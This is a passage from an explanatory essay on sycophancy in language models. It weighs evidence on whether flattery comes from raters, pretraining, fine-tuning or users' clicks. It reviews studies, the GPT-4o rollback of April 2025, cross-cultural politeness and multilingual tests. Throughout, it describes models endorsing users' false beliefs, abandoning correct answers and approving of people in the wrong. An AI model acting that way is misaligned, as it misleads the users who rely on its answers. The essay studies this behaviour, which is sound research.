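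At optimisation strength 5, training multiplies the odds of an endorsing reply by e^(5 × 0.24), or about 3.3. A model that endorsed the user's belief half the time before training does so 77% of the time afterwards. If group B makes up 80% of the pool instead, the share after training is 23%.

| Share of group A in the pool | Raters choose the endorsing reply | Reward gap | Model endorses after training at strength 1 | Model endorses after training at strength 5 |
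|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | +0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 56% | +0.24 | 56% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 44% | 23% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 12% |

At strength 1, this model endorses the belief exactly as often as its raters preferred the reply that endorsed it. Training at a higher strength exaggerates the majority's preference, so a 12-point lead among raters becomes a 54-point lead in the model's replies. Group B's users get the same model, even though most of their group's choices were against endorsing the belief.

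The 60% and 40% are invented, and strength 5 is arbitrary. A 12-point lead is slightly more than the largest agreeability gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in three public datasets, which was 10.6 points and included agreement with users who were right. The example also assumes that all endorsing replies score the same and all corrections score the same, that the reward model has learned the pool's average perfectly, and that training reaches the best possible result. Most importantly, it assumes that the groups differ in how much they like replies that endorse a user's mistake.

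The model's starting point matters as much as the pool. If the model already endorses the belief 90% of the time, the pool dominated by group A raises this to 97%, but the pool dominated by group B only lowers it to 73%. Raters who dislike sycophancy could therefore still end up with a sycophantic model.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Recent studies of open models suggest that much sycophancy is present before preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinion, and protected the user's self-image (social sycophancy). The figures in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

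| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
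| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was about +0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects, raising social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points. One of the largest later increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

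These results are compatible with the covariance formula, which predicts an increase only where endorsing replies score higher. They are evidence against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They are weaker evidence against the idea that sycophancy comes from human raters, for two reasons. Developers of open models often use AI judges for preference data, so the models may not show what human raters would have taught them. The example answers used for fine-tuning also often come from other chat models, as Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat examples did, and a model that imitates them can pick up habits that another company's raters rewarded. Nobody has measured how much of the sycophancy in example answers comes from those raters.

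Other studies place the origin of sycophancy at different stages of training, partly because they measure different behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards B. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Later training rarely changed how a model ranked such claims, so this kind of deference seems to come from pretraining.

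The results were different when users pushed back in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied that the answer didn't seem right, without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

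Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than trained models did, which seems to contradict this. But their users' objections escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence. Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its own answer's lead. Training after the base stage made these leads about two to twenty times larger, so a trained model can change its answer less often even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as a base model does.

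The largest study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), followed 30 models across 741 checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. It used short moral stories, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model changed its verdict. Most base models, which have had no training as assistants, already gave way, and later training sometimes increased this and sometimes reduced it. Models may give up a verdict that someone else wrote for them more easily than one they reached themselves, which could explain why Huang and Cai found more yielding in base models than Yao and colleagues did.

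Preference training mattered more for which questions a model gave way on. A base model's pattern of yielding predicted little of the released model's. For one version of OLMo 3, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning predicted the released model's pattern with a score of 0.53, and the checkpoint after preference training scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect prediction. Two models can therefore have the same average sycophancy but give way to users on different subjects. If raters' preferences have a cultural skew, it might show up in this pattern even when the average barely changes, but Huang and Cai didn't compare raters or cultures.

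An older finding about model size also suggests a source of sycophancy other than raters. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. A year later, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters. It increased with model size and again with instruction tuning. Raters can't have taught a base model to agree, unless its training data included text written by earlier chat models. A larger model may be better at predicting what someone with the user's views would want to read next.

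That finding is disputed too. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later models trained to follow instructions clearly agreed with the user. Yao and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a user's claim had much the same effect on the answer at every size.

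## Whose approval the model is seeking

People who say that sycophancy reflects someone's preferences may mean that the model repeats that person's opinions, or that the person decided what a pleasing reply sounds like and how wrong a user has to be before the model objects. A model may repeat one person's opinions while following standards set by another.

Suppose a user in Lagos writes that a married son should support his parents before he saves for a home of his own, a view that few of the American raters behind the model would share. The model replies that this shows deep love and integrity, that his feelings are completely valid and that he should be proud of himself. The opinion is the user's, but the praise and the talk of valid feelings come from replies that the raters preferred in comparisons.

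Suppose he adds that he has sent his parents this month's rent money and hasn't told his wife. Whether the model mentions the wife depends on other people's earlier decisions. A developer may have written a rule that covers such cases, raters may have preferred replies that left her out, or earlier users may have clicked thumbs down on replies that brought up awkward points. The man in Lagos probably had no say in these decisions. He might find the praise embarrassing or enjoy it as much as someone in Ohio would.

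A model that repeated its raters' opinions would have told him to put his own household first, so that version of the cultural argument fails. Sycophancy can even hide a skew in opinions. Ryan and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat's answers to survey questions were closer to American than to Nigerian opinion. Someone in Lagos may get a fairly American answer from such a model if he asks an open question, but get his own view back if he states it first. A test in which users state their opinions could therefore make a more sycophantic model look less Western.

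The version that survives is that a narrow group set the manner of the reply and the threshold for objecting.

### Whose opinion comes back

There is good evidence that the model echoes the opinions of the user it is talking to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain of Duke University tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, on three sets of questions in which the user first states a view. With no special instructions, the model picked the answer that matched the user's view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The researchers also gave it 1,591 personal disputes from Reddit, each told once from each side. In about a quarter of them, it assured both sides that they were not in the wrong, which it could not have done by applying one fixed set of opinions, whether American or Nigerian.

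Models also agree more when they have more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used a language model to write 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without first giving a one-paragraph profile of the person. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to that particular user rather than just to extra text.

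How readily a model objects also depends partly on the user. On average, the 14 models agreed without good reason 34.2% of the time when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user invited criticism. But a model can only respond to signals it has learned to recognise, and the way people signal that they don't want to be contradicted may vary from place to place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote everything in English. They also warn that their invented people reveal their preferences more plainly than real users do, so the effect of a profile is probably smaller in practice.

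### How often raters chose the more agreeable reply

The same study comes closest to directly testing whether different raters set different standards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three public collections of human choices: Anthropic's hh-rlhf; Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries; and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies and vote for one. They used a language model to place each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. They kept only the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, about 41,800 in total.

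For each dataset, they calculated the agreeability gap, which is how much more often the more validating reply was preferred than the less validating one.

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, judging as if they were the user | Visitors to the website | Recruited raters in five countries |
| Preferred reply was more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
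| Equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreeability gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is for agreement with users who are right. When the researchers counted only unjustified agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in hh-rlhf, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the preferred replies were also less likely to contradict a user who was right. People who vote for the more agreeable reply may therefore just dislike being corrected when they're right.

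The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, which are mistaken claims about right and wrong or about how to treat other people. In Chatbot Arena, the more validating reply led by 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it trailed by 2.3 points. Anthropic's raters were mostly American, whereas most of Community Alignment's comparisons are not in English. Raters from a wider range of cultures may like flattery less, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

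### Why the gap between datasets doesn't show a cultural effect

If language or nationality explained the difference, the English-language part of Community Alignment should look more like the other two datasets, which are almost entirely in English. That part has an agreeability gap of only +0.7. The gap for the other four languages works out at about +1.8, and a difference of one point could easily be chance.

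The choices of Community Alignment's American raters don't fit a cultural explanation either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split them by the type of claim the user had made. Americans favoured the more validating reply by 10.1 points when the claim was factual and false, but favoured the less validating one by 14.2 points when it was a debatable claim about the user. Averaging the 16 published figures, weighted by number of comparisons, gives a gap of about 1 point in favour of the less validating reply. That average is rough, because one conversation can count under several types of claim and the researchers left out the smallest groups. Still, Americans showed no general preference for agreement under Community Alignment's procedure, although Anthropic's mostly American pool did under a different procedure.

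The procedures differed in ways that could matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that shared beliefs add most to sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, and Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point gap fits this conjecture. Someone who sincerely believes that a neighbour deserves a nasty surprise will probably like a reply that agrees. Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to imagine themselves as the user, and their gap for such claims was only 3.4 points. Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of users who sounded closed to disagreement, and raters generally favoured validation more in conversations with such users.

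The datasets also differed in subject matter. Users made claims about themselves in 37% of Community Alignment conversations, compared with 13% in hh-rlhf and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Factual claims appeared in 59% of Community Alignment conversations and 92% of those in hh-rlhf.

Community Alignment's raters also chose among four replies, which the researchers split into pairs. Three of the four were written to differ in their values, but replies with different values can side with the user equally, which may be why 70% of the pairs were ties. Without the ties, the contrast between the datasets is smaller but still present, with the more validating reply winning 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

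Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. For the invalid moral claims, the paper reports only that each dataset supplied more than 100 comparisons, and with a sample near that minimum, chance alone could move a gap by ten points or more. When two other language models repeated the grading, the overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets, and smallest in Community Alignment. But the three graders agreed only modestly about which reply was more validating in individual pairs from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. The grading instructions were in English, so the grading may also have missed some ways that replies defer to the user in Hindi or Portuguese.

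These findings suggest that a developer could change how much its data rewards agreement without changing which countries its raters come from, for example by having people judge replies to someone else's questions. They don't show that raters in the five countries have the same taste for agreement, because the paper gives a separate breakdown only for the Americans and doesn't compare them with raters in India or Brazil who followed the same procedure.

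### Standards written for AI judges

A developer can also decide what counts as a pleasing reply without asking raters or users. If an AI judge scores the replies, that standard is in the judge's rubric, the written list of criteria it follows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a harmless-sounding rubric can teach sycophancy.

They started with about 3,600 values that earlier researchers had drawn from real conversations with an AI model, and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. These included empathy, courtesy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections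 even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value they also had a rubric that favoured its opposite.

The team trained a small Llama model on each of the 40 rubrics. The models trained to show the 20 values agreed without good reason 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended. Longer training might have widened it further.

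The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce an effect. When they tried 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

Claude's rubric for courtesy also makes it harder to attribute the standard to a culture. Many people in Lagos, Osaka and Ohio would say they value courtesy, but the rubric favoured replies that never contradict or embarrass the user, which is only one idea of what courtesy requires. A developer who used the rubric would apply that idea to everyone, and it would be hard to say whose preference it was. Claude learned to write such rubrics from its training text, from Anthropic's instructions and perhaps from earlier raters.

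The three results from the Meta study measure different things, so their sizes can't be ranked. The 10.6-point gap is in people's choices, which were not used to train any model in the study. The 2.95-point difference is between models trained on different rubrics, and the 6.97-point difference is between the same models with and without a user profile.

### When users' clicks became a reward

The best-known evidence that users are the source of sycophancy is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

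In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI says the reward signal based on users' clicks was one of several changes, which also included better use of the model's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each looked like an improvement when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the click signal probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

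OpenAI doesn't say what made up the primary signal. If human raters' choices were a large part of it, the raters were restraining the model's flattery while users' clicks increased it, which is nearly the reverse of the argument that sycophancy comes from raters. But the signal could have come mostly from AI judges or from checks against the company's written rules.

Users also influenced the release through a test before launch. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of them, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, whose work OpenAI describes as involving "judgment and taste" as well as knowledge of its written rules, thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The company ultimately decided how much flattery was too much, against the evidence of what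 its test users had liked.

OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may click thumbs up on a flattering reply and still get tired of a chatbot that flatters them every day. If so, users' preferences aren't a single standard, because they depend on when the company asks.

OpenAI hasn't published a test in which it removed only the clicks. This update also can't explain sycophancy in general. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, and readily found cases where it told people they were not in the wrong although Reddit's readers had decided they were.

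### Where ChatGPT's users are

If clicks help set the standard, it matters who is clicking. OpenAI doesn't publish that, or a full count of users by country. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page last updated in October 2026, ranks countries by messages per person. This measures how popular ChatGPT is in a country, but gives little indication of what share of all users live there. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the United States and India have the most users, while smaller rich countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands lead in the share of the population that uses ChatGPT.

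Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* puts the worldwide total at about 800 million, so roughly one user in eight would be in India. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports an estimate by the tracking firm Sensor Tower that almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada, and lists Brazil, Japan and France among the other large markets. The two sets of figures are only just compatible, since together they would leave the United States barely ahead of India.

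According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's data show that the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, relative to each continent's starting number. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that people under 35 still send the largest share of messages. In India, 18-to-24-year-olds send the most, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*.

None of the rater pools whose make-up is public is nearly this widely spread. If users' clicks were the main source of sycophancy, it would be hard to defend the claim that sycophancy reflects the taste of a narrow group, at least in terms of nationality. The man in Lagos would still get replies shaped by what pleases other people, but those people would include users in Mumbai and São Paulo.

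That conclusion may be too strong. Most of these figures are from 2026, and OpenAI's roughly 500 million weekly users may have come from a different mix of countries when it withdrew the update in 2025. People who click the buttons may also differ from those who don't. If Americans click more often than Indians, or if OpenAI gives some clicks more weight than others, the feedback could be much more American than the users are. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that with so many users "across every culture and context", a single default can't suit everyone.

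### Whether people choose flattery

Experiments are a more controlled way to find out whether users like sycophantic replies. In March 2026, *Science* published the final version of Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people, all based in the United States and fluent in English. In two, participants read about a dispute, imagined being the person Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

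Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In both experiments for which the researchers give a percentage, people who had received approval were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised their ratings in general. People often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have thought they were choosing flattery.

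Participants in the first experiment, who only imagined the dispute and so judged more like raters, rated approving responses 9% higher. So did participants who had discussed their own conflict, as users would. At least in this setting, having a personal stake didn't seem to make approval more attractive. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Chatbot Arena's large gap comes from people voting on their own questions, though reading one reply and holding an eight-round conversation are very different tasks.

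In their third experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with one that few people would like, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer it to a balanced answer.

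In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people in the United States discuss a personal problem with chatbots and choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging one. The chatbots were unlabelled and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of participants. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Almost half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side, so a company that gives everyone the majority's favourite will disappoint many people even within a single country.

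In a separate survey of 228 Americans, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants said they valued care and validation much more from friends and family than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Someone could sincerely say they want advice from a chatbot and then choose the chatbot that makes them feel understood.

The November 2026 study by Naveed and Fain suggests that people like agreement only up to a point. They randomly assigned 200 people in the United States to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first while staying respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic and one had no special instructions. Participants were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version and gave it an average of 3.7 for respect on a five-point scale, compared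 with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one.

But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default, which had no instructions. The default was already quite agreeable, as the tests of stated opinions had shown. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the default ended up with the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. If the result holds up, a developer gains little approval by making a chatbot more sycophantic than the default, and gives up a lot of accuracy.

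The accuracy-first version may have received low ratings more for its tone than for its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. A chatbot that disagreed more warmly might have done as well as the default. In a second experiment, 198 other Americans got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between the four versions of the chatbot.

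These experiments on approval and choice involved 3,303 people in total, all in the United States. All three teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most of the participants whose ethnicity Cheng and colleagues reported were white. So the best evidence that users like flattery comes from English-speaking Americans doing paid tasks online, who have a lot in common with some of the raters. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on participants' demographic traits, but they couldn't test whether it depended on country. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the effects of sycophantic AI could be larger, smaller or reversed in populations with different norms around social support.

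## Where courtesy ends and sycophancy begins in different cultures

Agreement counts as sycophancy when the situation called for correction, and people brought up with different manners may disagree about when it does. If researchers draw the line where Americans would, their tests could count another culture's good manners as sycophancy and miss flattery that takes an unfamiliar form.

### Face and its critics

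The main research on social sycophancy takes its idea of manners from sociology and linguistics. Goffman (1955), in *On Face-Work*, defined face as the positive social value a person claims in an encounter through the role others think they are playing. A manager who presents herself as competent loses face when a colleague points out a basic error in her budget, and the others at the table may pretend not to notice. Goffman openly followed Chinese usage, so the concept wasn't purely Western from the start.

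The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later built a theory of politeness on face, and meant it to hold for all languages. They split face in two. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the first, while requests and advice threaten the second. In their theory, a speaker weighs how serious a threat is:

W = D + P + R

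Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. As W grows, the speaker moves from plain speech to friendly or apologetic wording, then to hints, and finally to silence.

Scholars of Japanese, Chinese and Korean objected that the concept of negative face is based on an Anglo-American ideal of personal autonomy that isn't universal. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Japanese speakers care less about their own territory than about their position in a group and whether it accepts them. In Japanese, "Today is Saturday" can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu* depending on who is listening, although the remark threatens nobody's face. People who have just met say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, which is polite even though it literally asks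 a favour of the other person.

*The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness* (Haugh, 2005) suggests that Japanese politeness acknowledges where people belong and where they stand. A student often drops the polite suffix *san* when talking to a close friend, which marks the two as one group, but adds it to the friend's name when talking to the friend's parents. These choices have little to do with anyone's freedom to act.

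In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi defends Brown and Levinson's two kinds of face: positive face, the desire for approval, and negative face, the desire not to be imposed on. In Pizziconi's view, Japanese speakers protect both, and cultures differ in what makes someone lose face and in how openly others must attend to it. Much of the variation would then come from R, the weight a culture gives to a particular imposition, which Pizziconi thinks Brown and Levinson neglected.

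On sycophancy, the two camps are closer than they sound, because both accept that the right amount of deference varies. Face theory can describe what a flattering reply does for the user, but it doesn't define how much deference is too much.

### What ELEPHANT measures

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face. (Myra Cheng also led the experiments on approving chatbots described earlier.) To decide what is excessive, they compared 11 models with people who had answered the same questions. GPT-4o scored the replies, and agreed with expert annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure. The results for 3,027 requests for advice were:

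| The reply | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did across these requests and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which readers had decided that the poster was at fault.

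Counting indirect advice as sycophancy is the choice most open to a cultural objection because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, indirectness is ordinary courtesy in many places. But excluding indirect advice lowers the average gap on the advice requests only from 47 points to 39.

The human baseline is a bigger problem. It uses the top-voted comment on the Reddit forum, where strangers judge strangers in English. One such comment told a man who kept asking a woman out that it looked "desperate and creepy". Few Americans would say that to a colleague, so the baseline reflects the forum's manners as well as American ones. Cheng and colleagues concede that Reddit leans towards Western and American norms, that they tested only in English, and that critics call face theory ethnocentric. Nobody knows how large the gap between model and human answers would be if the human answers came from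 another group, such as office workers in Osaka.

A second test doesn't use this baseline. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit's readers had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. Naveed and Fain later used these pairs. Models had to judge whether the person asking was at fault in each version. On average, they cleared the asker in both versions in 48% of disputes, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. Cheng and colleagues reason that a person would side with only one party, whatever their norms.

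That isn't quite true, because someone might think that neither party behaved badly, and the two permitted verdicts don't allow for this view. The retellings are also imperfect. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones cut the measured rate by 13 points, but a good deal of inconsistency remained. Even with perfect retellings, the test can only detect a model that changes sides, so a model that applied the norms of one American forum to everybody would get a perfect score.

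Cheng and colleagues tried the same method on 858 stories about breaches of etiquette, based on norms from 75 countries. The models endorsed both parties 34% of the time on average, from 10% for Claude to 74% for Mistral 7B. These scores had almost no relation to the Reddit ones. DeepSeek V3 scored 65% on Reddit and 11% here, while Gemini scored 15% and 49%. Endorsing both sides may often be sensible here, since a guest who didn't know a custom and a host who took offence can both have acted reasonably. The researchers don't break the rates down by country, so the results can't show whether models flatter people more in some cultures.

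They also added a line to the advice requests saying the user was from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany or China. The scores barely changed. If people in those countries want different amounts of directness, the models weren't adjusting for that. However, a bare mention of nationality in an English prompt is a weak cue.

### When yes is the wrong answer

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers that they expect others to refuse. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 role-play scenes set in Iran. About 70% call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. They gave all the scenes to five models and 30 of the scenes to 33 people.

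| Who replied | Right where taarof is expected | Right where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as foreigners, though the human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people. A general-purpose politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. This gap weakens one of ELEPHANT's checks, in which GPT-4o rated human replies as polite or not, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the sycophancy scores (0.27 at most). The check shows that sycophancy differs from politeness as GPT-4o rates it, but people in Tehran may judge politeness differently.

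The taarof scenes show that agreeing with someone's words is a poor measure of deference, though they don't measure sycophancy, because accepting a free ride doesn't flatter the driver. The passenger honours the driver by refusing his offer. Similarly, a user who shows a chatbot a poem and calls it worthless may be expressing modesty, and courtesy then requires the chatbot to disagree. If the poem is bad, disagreeing is also flattery.

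When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the prompts into Persian, all five models improved. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in cases where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The models had evidently already learned much of the custom, and their preference data had not erased it. This counts against the strong claim that one group's manners spread everywhere, at least for users who write in their own language.

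Preference training can also teach the custom. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 532 examples of suitable and unsuitable replies, and direct preference optimization improved it about twice as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

### Agreement in other languages

In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) adapted Beacon, an English test in which a model chooses between a principled reply and one that sides with the user. Four small open models chose the agreeing reply 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi than in English. The difference was largest for requests for advice, at 20 and 25 points in the two models where it was statistically significant.

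For one of the models, a version of Qwen, Sattigeri tested the effects of language and content separately. Literal Hindi translations of the English prompts raised the rate of agreeing replies by 2 percentage points, and prompts adapted to Indian settings raised it by another 14 (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). Each version had 50 prompts, so Qwen must have chosen the agreeing reply for none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted prompts. The 14-point effect of culture is therefore a difference of seven prompts.

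The adapted prompts may have been harder to judge. An AI model drafted them and two annotators edited them. The annotators agreed on which reply was the principled one 78 to 84% of the time, so they disagreed about as often as the models chose the "sycophantic" reply. They settled these cases by discussion and revision, but some of the measured sycophancy, especially for advice, could be a reasonable difference of opinion about how to behave. The published rate of 21.7% for Llama 3 also doesn't match any whole number of prompts out of 50.

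Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, used more prompts and more languages. They took 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism from old tweets, had GPT-4o translate them, and asked three older models whether they agreed.

| Share of opinions the model agreed with | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
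|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

Language-exclusive sycophancy means that a model agrees with an opinion in exactly one language and disagrees or stays neutral in all the others. That language was most often Arabic for Claude and GPT-4o mini, and Chinese for Gemini.

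Culture is an unlikely explanation for much of this. Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese, and no account of Iberian or Latin American manners predicts such a gap. Small differences in how GPT-4o translated the question could produce the gap. The prompts also attribute each opinion to "one of my friends", so a model that agreed was not clearly siding with the user. Its own opinions might have differed between languages. Testing each opinion and its opposite would have distinguished these explanations, because only a sycophantic model would tend to agree with both.

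Neither study asked Hindi or Arabic speakers how much agreement they consider normal. The studies also didn't compare models trained on different raters' choices, so a higher rate in one language can't show whose preferences caused it.

### One flawed plan, several replies

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a lunch café. She expects to sell 80 lunches a day, 26 days a month, and to make $3 on each after paying for ingredients. Rent and wages come to $9,000 a month. She is about to sign the lease and hasn't noticed that, by her own figures, she would have only $6,240 a month to cover rent and wages, so she would lose $2,760 every month.

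In a blunt reply, the chatbot tells her that the plan loses money and that she shouldn't sign. In a softened reply, it compliments the menu, suggests she check the numbers again, and shows that she would need to sell about 116 lunches a day to break even. In an approving reply, it praises her courage and wishes her luck. The chatbot can also flatter her in harsh words, by telling her to stop dithering and sign.

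| Reply | Tone | Does she learn of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Harsh | Yes |
| Softened | Warm | Yes |
| Approving | Warm | No |
| "Stop dithering" | Harsh | No |

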